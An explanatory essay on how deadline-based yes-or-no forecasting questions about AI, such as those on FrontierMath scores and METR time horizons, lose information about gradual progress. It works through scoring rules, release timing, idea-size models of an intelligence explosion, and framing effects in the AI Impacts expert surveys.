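# How yes-or-no questions with deadlines distort forecasts of gradual AI progress

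## What a deadline question asks and how AI capability is measured

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often answer a deadline question, which is a yes-or-no question about whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. AI capability, however, mostly changes gradually. It also changes unevenly, so a system can improve quickly at one kind of task and slowly at another, and some of the change comes from people learning to get more out of existing systems. A yes-or-no answer conveys little of this, even when the forecasters knew a good deal about it.

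A real example is *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, a question on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. It received probabilities from 293 people and resolved No. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of marking the answers) run by the research organisation Epoch AI.

FrontierMath has grown since its launch, so the name alone leaves some doubt about which problems count. Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024 with 300 problems in three tiers, ranging from hard undergraduate work to exploratory problems like those early doctoral students meet, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, fifty research-level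 problems, on which the best score at launch was about 5%. The title of the Metaculus question doesn't specify a tier, but the answer is No either way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%. On Tier 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

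So the No was correct, but it would also have been correct if the best score had stayed at 2% or reached 84%. The best score actually rose roughly twentyfold in little more than a year, and it kept rising after the deadline. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the problems in the original three tiers, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By 12 June, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was at 87%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The crossing date, the day a measured capability first reaches a threshold, seems to have come less than six months after the deadline.

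It only "seems" so because Epoch AI corrected the test in between. An audit had found errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 123 corrections and 5 removals in the original tiers. If all 128 faults had prevented a flawless mathematician from matching the official answer, that mathematician would have scored about 57% on the old version. Some of the faults may have been milder, but Epoch AI called the errors critical, and a score of 85% on the old version was probably impossible for any model. Forecasters did not know this. The Metaculus page lists an error rate of "probably 10%" among its considerations. The No of December 2025 therefore partly reflected errors in the test as well as the capability of AI.

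The corrected Tier 4 allows a fairer comparison, because Epoch AI has rerun older models on it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports a score of 32% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released three weeks before the Metaculus deadline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports 97.6% on the same tier for GPT-6 Astra, which came out nine months after GPT-5.2. That score works out to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

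### The parts of a deadline question

Manifold is a prediction market where people trade on outcomes with play money, and the price serves as a probability. Its question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* is a good example because it has the same threshold as the Metaculus question, a deadline one year later, and complete written rules.

The event is an AI model achieving a certain average accuracy on FrontierMath. The threshold, the level of performance needed for a yes, is anything above 85.0%. The date is midnight Pacific time on 1 January 2027. The resolution criteria are the written rules for how the question is settled, by whom and on what evidence. They allow any credible report, including blog posts, and exclude obvious cheating, such as training a model on the test problems. The resolver, the person or body that applies the rules, is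 the market's creator, who reserves "discretion" over which results are valid.

Small differences in the rules can matter as much as the threshold. A remark in the considerations on the Metaculus page says that "tool use is not allowed". OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced a record of 40.3% on the original tiers, but the model had access to a Python tool. If the remark was right, that result did not count.

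The Manifold market is harder to resolve because its creator ruled in December 2024 that only the original benchmark would count, whatever Epoch AI added later. Claude Fable 5's 87% clears the threshold, but on a version in which Epoch AI had changed or removed more than 40% of the problems. One trader had proposed making an exception for "small tweaks/corrections". The resolver has to decide whether these changes are small, so the same mathematical ability could lead to a Yes or a No. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* avoids this problem with a rule that an updated version of comparable difficulty replaces the old one. A resolver can also cancel a question, as Metaculus did with the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*.

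Surveys use deadline questions too. The AI Digest survey on 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. People who disagree about the pace of AI also use deadline questions as the terms of bets or similar public commitments. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives an 85% chance that a leading AI system will score over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, by the end of August 2026. Khoja offers such numbers as "a clear basis for disagreement". Deadline questions are useful because people who could argue for years about whether AI progress is fast can agree on a date for checking whose forecast was closer.

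The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a drop from 0.0999 to 0.0934 as a worthwhile improvement. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe.

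It can only mark the question that someone asked, though. Metaculus also ran a version that asked for the score itself, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Early in 2025 its fifteen forecasters had a median of 65.7%, with half of their probability between 52% and 78.5%. Read as a bell curve, that forecast gives about a 16% chance of a score above 85%. Entered on the yes-or-no question, 16% would have earned

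(0.16 − 0)² ≈ 0.026,

which is a very good mark for a forecast whose median was 25 percentage points too high. (A Yes would have cost it 0.71.) The CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a whole distribution over a number, would have picked up the miss.

### Benchmark scores and time horizons

A model's benchmark score depends on how the tester runs the test. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI lets the model reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The score is the percentage of problems the model answers correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong. The model may use up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) on each problem, and at 660,000 it has to submit. Epoch AI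 used to allow only 100,000. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit and 29% with a limit ten times as high.

Some benchmarks use scales other than percentages. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the starting code scores 0 and a standard set by human experts scores 1, so a model that beats the experts' standard scores above 1.

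METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, measures capability in units of human working time. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length; for the rest it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, to the agent's results against the logarithm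 of task length. For a task that takes an expert *t* minutes, such a curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)).

The fit estimates *a*, which reflects the agent's overall strength, and *b*, which reflects how fast its success falls off each time the task doubles in length. The probability of success is 50% when a = b·log₂ t, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. For 80%, a − b·log₂ t must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b) minutes. The 80% horizon is always shorter, often by a lot. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. With an illustrative *b* of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. A deadline question about time horizons therefore has to specify the success rate as well as the number of hours, since the same model can be past the threshold at 50% and far short of it at 80%.

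A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the AI's chance on each one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Averages over tasks like these are smooth even where performance on single tasks is uneven.

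### Ability, test results and public reports

Resolvers judge deadline questions about AI by published results, which depend on a test, even though most of these questions sound as if they are about what a model could do.

A model's test result can differ widely from its ability. In October 2025, the best single run that Epoch AI had seen on the original FrontierMath tiers scored 29%. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and all the models on record had together solved 57%. The Metaculus page lists "Result of 49% reached recently" as a consideration, which probably comes from a similar figure for ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system. It solved 49% of the problems at least once in sixteen runs, but only 27% in a typical single run. Epoch AI guessed that the models of that time would solve less than 70% of the problems even with unlimited runs, and some traders on Manifold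 attributed this limit to a "fundamental wall" in the models' design. The 2026 audit makes it likely that faulty problems accounted for much of the limit.

A model's score can also depend on who runs the test. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that in early 2025 OpenAI reported over 32% for its model o3-mini with a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11% from the same model with its own software. Technical problems can also affect how a test is run. Epoch AI got its 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 by typing the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand, because its automated set-up kept timing out.

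Public reports can also understate or overstate what AI can do. They can understate it by coming late or not at all. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a published time horizon. If one of them was the first to pass some threshold, no METR figure showed it at the time. Reports can overstate capability by leaving out failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom take up the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that developers announce the open problems their AI has solved but not the ones it failed to solve, so nobody knows the success rate. They gave five AIs the same 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra, which had just scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved 3%, and the others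 solved none. A question about whether an AI will solve some open problem by some date can resolve Yes on a single announced success, with no record of how many attempts came before it.

A deadline question distorts when its answer misleads people about the underlying trend even though the forecaster is well informed. Ordinary forecasting error, by contrast, comes from not knowing enough. Suppose that in November 2024 someone had known every FrontierMath score of the next two years. The right forecast on the Metaculus question would still have been 0%, with a perfect Brier score of zero, but a reader who saw only that 0% could reasonably have concluded that AI would make little progress in mathematics.

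## How a smooth trend becomes a yes or a no

The answer to a deadline question can move from unlikely to likely while the forecast behind it barely changes. A simple model shows why. Suppose that capability, on some suitable scale, rises along a straight line:

capability at time *t* = *a* + *bt*.

Here *a* is the level today, *b* is the gain per month, and *t* is the number of months from now. Let *c* be the threshold and *d* the number of months until the deadline. The line reaches the threshold when *a* + *bt* = *c*, so the crossing date is

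*t* = (*c* − *a*)/*b*.

If a forecaster knew *a* and *b* exactly and capability never strayed from the line, the answer would be certain. Real forecasters are unsure where capability will be at the deadline. Suppose their uncertainty has the shape of a bell curve centred on the line, with a standard deviation of σ. The chance of a yes is then about

Φ((*a* + *bd* − *c*)/σ).

The expression *a* + *bd* − *c* is the margin by which the trend clears the threshold at the deadline, and it is negative if the trend falls short. Dividing by σ converts the margin to standard deviations, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result to a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%.

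Φ is steepest at zero. Raising the margin from zero to half a standard deviation increases the probability from 50% to 69%, while raising it from two standard deviations to two and a half adds less than 2 percentage points. The probability of a yes is therefore most sensitive to small changes in the margin when the trend ends near the threshold, and almost insensitive to them when it ends far above or below.

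Several kinds of uncertainty go into σ. The forecaster may be wrong about the current level or about the rate, capability may depart from the line, and the test that settles the question has errors of its own. If these are independent, their squares add up:

σ² = σ_a² + *d*²σ_b² + σ_e²,

where σ_a is the uncertainty about the current level, σ_b the uncertainty about the rate, and σ_e covers the rest. The rate is multiplied by *d*, so it matters more for distant deadlines.

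### Choosing the scale

The model needs a scale on which progress is roughly a straight line. For time horizons, that scale is usually the number of doublings. METR compared several curves for AI models released up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola.

Some doublings can be harder to achieve than others, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human working time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to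 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the steady doubling over time, since release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The example below starts well above 30 minutes, where the straight line is a reasonable approximation.

### A worked example

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The deadline is 13 months later, at the end of 2026. The uncertainty at the deadline, σ, is one doubling, so the result has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between half and twice the trend value.

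With a doubling time of 7 months, the horizon doubles 13/7 ≈ 1.86 times and reaches about 17.5 hours. A 24-hour threshold is 0.46 doublings higher, so the chance of a yes is Φ(−0.46), or 32%. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Threshold | Crossing date, 7-month doubling | Chance of yes | Crossing date, 4-month doubling | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | month 12.1 | 55% | month 6.9 | 94% |
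| 24 hours | month 16.2 | 32% | month 9.3 | 82% |
| 40 hours | month 21.4 | 12% | month 12.2 | 58% |

All three figures for the 7-month doubling time come from the same forecast. A headline writer could report it as "more likely than not" or as "one chance in eight", depending on the threshold in the question.

The two doubling times are close to the estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), which are about 210 days historically and about 135 days in 2025, or roughly 6.9 and 4.4 months. Using the shorter doubling time instead of the longer one raises the answer to the 24-hour question from 32% to 82%. A forecaster who gave each doubling time an even chance would answer 57%, as would someone who was confident that the doubling time was 5.2 months.

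The σ of one doubling is also realistic. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon METR would have reported by the end of the year. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th about 40, although Cotra expected METR to be unable to measure a value that high accurately. Those figures imply a σ of about 0.8 or 0.9 doublings. The same forecast would have given a probability of 80% for a threshold of 15 hours, 50% for 24 and 20% for 40.

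The probability depends even more on the threshold when there is less uncertainty. If σ were only a quarter of a doubling, the 7-month trend would give a 69% chance of reaching 16 hours, 3% for 24 hours and almost 0% for 40 hours.

Revisions to the test can also have a large effect. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human working times used to calculate the horizons. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR adopted that change before the deadline and the record rose by the same proportion, the chance of passing 24 hours on the 7-month trend would go from 32% to between 46% and 54%, without any change in what AI can do.

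The example also treats the horizon at the deadline as the record so far. This is not quite right, because a record cannot fall, while the bell curve gives a 3% chance that the horizon ends below its starting value of 4 hours and 49 minutes.

### What one threshold leaves out

A probability for one threshold determines only the ratio of the margin to σ. A forecaster with a median of 22 hours and an 80% range of 17 to 28 hours would answer 32% to the 24-hour question. So would a forecaster with a median of 16 hours and an 80% range of about 5 to 50 hours. A second question with a 16-hour threshold would distinguish them, because the first would answer 95% and the second 50%.

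Once a forecast is well past the threshold, further increases also barely change the probability, so anyone following only the yes-or-no question would hardly notice them. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Cotra then raised the January forecast for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. With a σ of one doubling, a median of 100 hours gives a 98% chance of passing 24 hours, and a median of 200 hours gives 99.9%.

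Scoring loses information in a similar way. Suppose one forecaster expects a 7-month doubling time and another expects 4 months, so their medians for the deadline are about 17.5 and 46 hours. The table shows each forecaster's Brier score on the 24-hour question and the CRPS of their whole forecast, measured in doublings, if the record turns out to be 23 hours and if it turns out to be 25. Lower is better for both scores.

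| Record at the deadline | Brier score, 7-month forecaster | Brier score, 4-month forecaster | CRPS, 7-month forecaster | CRPS, 4-month forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 hours | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 25 hours | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The 7-month forecaster is closer in both cases and gets the better CRPS in both. The Brier score reverses the ranking because of a two-hour difference in the record. Such accidents tend to even out over many varied questions, but on a single question they can determine which forecaster looks right.

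There is an exact relationship between the two scores. Let *P*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the outcome exceeds a threshold *z*, and let *o*(*z*) be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score at that threshold is (*P*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))², and

CRPS = ∫ (*P*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*.

The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of the yes-or-no questions at every threshold. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) gives the same identity for averages over many forecasts. A single deadline question gives the Brier score at only one threshold.

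*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) similarly showed that any suitable score for a single-number forecast is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each threshold. For a forecast of the median, the elementary score is zero unless the threshold lies between the forecast and the outcome. The Metaculus forecasters' median and the actual best score on FrontierMath were both below 85%, so the question with that threshold could not reveal their miss. A threshold of 50% or 60% would have revealed it.

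### The cost of cutting a measurement in two

Statisticians have studied a related loss of information in medical and psychological research, where investigators often use a continuous measurement to sort people into a high group and a low group. Two groups, like a deadline question, are easy to analyse and explain, but statisticians mostly advise against splitting people this way.

The standard result concerns a normal variable *X*, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, split at its median. Positive values become +1 and negative values become −1. The correlation between *X* and its split version is the average absolute value of *X*, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Its square is 2/π, or about 0.64, so the split discards about 36% of the information. A researcher estimating an average from the split data needs about 157 observations to match the precision of 100 original ones.

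A cut away from the median loses more. If the cut is *z* standard deviations from the mean, the share of information that survives is

φ(*z*)² / (Φ(*z*)(1 − Φ(*z*))),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. On the 7-month trend, the 16-hour threshold keeps 63% of the information, the 24-hour threshold 59% and the 40-hour threshold 37%. A threshold two standard deviations from the trend keeps only 13%. More cuts help a good deal, and three of them, dividing the distribution into four equal groups, keep 86%.

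These percentages apply only partly to forecasting. They measure how much someone can learn about the trend's position from a resolved question if they see only the yes or no. But a resolver usually has to look up the actual number, and anyone else can read it too, so the information is missing only from the score. Forecasts are not limited to two values either, and a probability of 32% is more informative than a plain "no". The formula also assumes a bell curve of known width, while AI forecasters are often unsure of the width. The 36% is best taken as the smallest loss a single threshold can cause under favourable conditions, since few question writers put the threshold exactly at the median.

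### Releases and tests come in steps

The model so far assumes that people can measure capability on any day. In practice, they can measure it only when a company releases an AI system and someone tests it. The public record therefore rises in steps, even if capability inside the companies rises smoothly.

METR's results for 2025 show the steps. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, followed by records of 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR added these models to its page on 16 April, 20 July and 6 August. A question about whether METR would report a horizon of at least two hours would have resolved No with a deadline of 5 August and Yes with a deadline one day later, even though the pace of progress did not change overnight.

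A release one week after the deadline turns a yes into a no in the same way, and so does slow testing. Opus 4.5 was available in November 2025, but METR did not add it to its page until 19 December. A question with an early December deadline that depended on that page would have excluded a model people were already using.

In the worked example, suppose that companies release record-setting models every three months and that testing takes two weeks. At a deadline picked at random, the public record is on average two months behind the trend. With a 7-month doubling time, that lag lowers the chance of passing 24 hours from 32% to 23%. The chance is 30% if the latest tested model came out two weeks before the deadline, and 17% if it came out three and a half months before. A forecaster who knows the companies' release schedules can therefore forecast the question better without knowing anything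 more about AI capability.

Measurement error also counteracts the delay. A record is the highest of several results, so a result that is too high by luck remains the record until a better model beats it. How far this offsets the delay depends on how many models are tested and how large the errors are.

Some steps are much larger than a smooth trend would suggest. Cotra registered forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024, when the best FrontierMath score was about 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had reached about 24%, according to Planned Obsolescence. A question about whether any model would pass 20% by the end of 2024 would have resolved Yes because of that announcement, but it would have resolved No if OpenAI had waited until mid-January to announce the same result.

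Opus 4.6 was another large step. If the horizon had doubled every 7 months from Opus 4.5, it would have been a little over 6 hours when Opus 4.6 was released. METR estimated 12 hours, almost a full doubling above that. Some or all of the gap may be measurement error, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the error is normally distributed in doublings, its standard deviation is about 0.9, nearly as large as the whole σ in the worked example. Planned Obsolescence noted that METR had only 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

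So it isn't clear how uneven progress is. In August 2025 Greenblatt judged that the year's progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jumps, despite big increases in training. The later evidence is harder to read because the test was reaching its limits. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The 24-hour and 40-hour thresholds are both above that, so a model could pass them without METR being able to confirm it. The problem seems to have continued, since the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

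### Many small ideas or a few large ones

Research itself may also advance in steps, regardless of release dates. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works out how the size of these steps affects the timing of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. In the paper's model, ideas arrive at random, and each one multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Ideas also come faster as capability grows, at a rate proportional to capability raised to the power 0.39. Because this power is positive, capability in the model becomes infinite at some finite date, which the paper calls the explosion time.

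The comparison varies only the size of the ideas. The initial average growth rate is fixed at the equivalent of one doubling every 4.5 months. Times in the table are in months.

| Gain from each idea | Average explosion time | 5% chance it comes before | 5% chance it comes after | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 | practically 0% |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 0.7% |
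| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9 | 57.0 | 20% |

When progress comes from many small ideas, early and late arrivals average out, so the date of the explosion is predictable. When progress depends on a few large ideas, one early or late arrival can move the date by years. Large ideas make the explosion later on average but more likely within the first year. A question with a one-year deadline would capture the higher chance of an early explosion but miss the delay in the average date.

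The result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that ideas are independent and always help, and that the wait for each one follows an exponential distribution, so a long wait doesn't make the next idea more likely to arrive soon. It also assumes that the strength of the feedback stays constant and ignores shortages of computing power or data. Nobody has measured the size of a typical idea, and the higher chance of an early explosion also depends on which growth rate the comparison holds fixed. An infinite value in the model is also different from a threshold on a test. Li and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts.

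They also considered uncertainty about the strength of the feedback. If there is a real chance that it is positive but close to zero, the average wait becomes infinite, even among cases where an explosion is certain to come eventually. Under one illustrative set of beliefs, the median wait given an explosion was 17.3 months in the version without random ideas, but there was a 15% chance of waiting more than five years. The straight-line model behaves similarly, because its crossing date is (*c* − *a*)/*b*, and a rate *b* close to zero pushes that date very far into the future. Symmetrical uncertainty about the rate therefore becomes lopsided uncertainty about the date, with a long tail of late dates.

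Step size affects these forecasts even without feedback or an explosion. If ideas arrive at random at a constant rate, and the horizon doubles every 7 months on average, then raising it from 4 hours and 49 minutes to more than 24 hours takes 17 ideas that each lengthen it by 10%, or three that each double it. The chance of passing 24 hours within 6 months is below 0.1% with the small ideas and about 6% with the large ones. Within 13 months the chances are 20% and 28%, and within 30 months they are more than 99% and 80%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the average pace of progress and still give different answers to all three deadline questions.

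## Asking for a probability by a year or a year for a probability

Each forecaster in the examples so far had one probability distribution and based every answer on it. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that real people don't do this, because their answers depend on whether they have to give a probability or a year. In the fixed-years framing, respondents are given several years and estimate a probability for each ("How likely is it by 2040?"), so they are answering a series of deadline questions. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they are given several probabilities and estimate a year for each ("By what year is it 50% likely?").

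The two framings should lead to the same forecast. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the event has happened by year *t*. Forecasters estimate *F*(*t*) for a given year in a fixed-years question, and the year when *F*(*t*) reaches a given probability in a fixed-probabilities question. Someone who names 2040 as the 50% year should therefore give 2040 a probability of 50%. The medians of large groups should also agree. If half the people in a group name 2040 or earlier as their 50% year, half should also give 2040 a probability of at least 50%.

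### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in California that surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The surveys' central question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider whether HLMI was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

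*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which received 352 responses from people who had published at two leading conferences, a response rate of 21%. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports 738 responses from the same two conferences, a rate of 17%. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), expanded to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Most respondents saw only some of the questions.

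The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire uses both framings. One version asks how many years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing, and the other asks how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions ended at 50 years. The 40 was a typing error in 2016 that AI Impacts kept so that later surveys would be comparable.) In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned half the participants to each framing and kept each person in the same framing throughout.

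The table shows the median answers for 2016, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and for 2023, from a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Question about HLMI | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
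| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | 50% |

In 2016, people asked for a year expected a 50% chance within 40 years, but people asked for a probability put the chance within 40 years at only 30%. In 2023, answers under one framing implied a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, while answers under the other implied the same chances within 10 and 40 years, twice as long.

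The researchers combined these answers into a single forecast by first fitting a curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities such as waiting times, and chose the curve with the smallest squared differences from the person's stated probabilities. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year, giving the two framings equal weight, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third.

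The gap remains after this processing. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports a wait of 29 years from the people who gave years and 46 from those who gave probabilities. The 2023 figures were 17 and 34. The framing made a difference of 17 years both times, more than the 13 years by which the pooled date moved between the two surveys. But the wait became 12 years shorter under both framings, so the surveys are better evidence that researchers had come to expect the milestone sooner than they are of any particular date.

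Grace and colleagues also found the gap in a regression on the 2016 answers that adjusted for region, seniority, gender and citations. People who gave years expected HLMI about 29% sooner than people who gave probabilities, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 1% to 49%, *p* = 0.044). Region had a larger effect, with respondents who had studied in North America expecting to wait nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

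Adamczewski's reanalysis makes it unlikely that the curve fitting produced the gap. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used curves that passed through every point, the pooled results hardly changed. The raw medians in the table, which involve no fitting, also show the gap.

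### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecasts put full automation much later than HLMI. Yet it should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation.

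| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The difference between HLMI and full automation appears in both framings. In 2016, the median respondent who gave years expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and of full automation within 90. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

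Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what caused the difference. It is a framing effect if respondents understood both questions to be about the same event, but the questions also differed in several other ways.

One difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Fear of disruption could make the dates for full automation later, but it would have to be extreme. In 2023 the median probabilities within 20 years were 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. If these refer to the same event, then

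2% ≥ (chance of no major disruption) × 30%,

so the chance of no disruption could be at most about 7%. The typical respondent would have to think a major disruption of science within 20 years was at least 93% likely. (This treats the medians of two groups as the beliefs of one person, but the discrepancy is far too large for that to matter much.)

The questions also came in a different order. Before they reached full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such an occupation may well have made full automation seem further off. It can't be the whole explanation, because the forecasts were already inconsistent before respondents named one. In 2016 the median 50% date for automating the work of an AI researcher was 50 years away, ten years later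 than the date for HLMI, although HLMI includes every task that AI researchers do. Thinking in terms of jobs seems to lead to later dates even without the prompt to think of a late one.

The remaining explanations concern how respondents understood the questions. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues thought people might include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. If so, the two groups were forecasting different events, and their dates don't contradict each other.

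Adamczewski prefers to treat HLMI and full automation as one question in two framings and to merge the answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One reason is that a merged figure stops writers from picking the date they like. Of seven papers that quoted either result from the 2023 survey, six quoted only the HLMI date and one quoted both. But if the respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Publishing both dates side by side, with their definitions, seems safer, even though many writers will still quote only one.

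### How uniform the effect is

According to AI Impacts' page on the 2016 survey, people "consistently" give later forecasts when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year matching a given probability. The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. For 24 of them, ten years was one of the median answers from people who gave years, so the two framings can be compared directly at that date. People who gave probabilities had later forecasts on 15 of these milestones, equal forecasts on 5 and earlier ones on 4. For example, people who gave years put the 50% date for a top-forty pop song ten years away, while people who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 27.5%. For transcribing speech, people who gave probabilities had the earlier forecast, putting the chance within ten years at 65%, compared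 with 50% for people who gave years.

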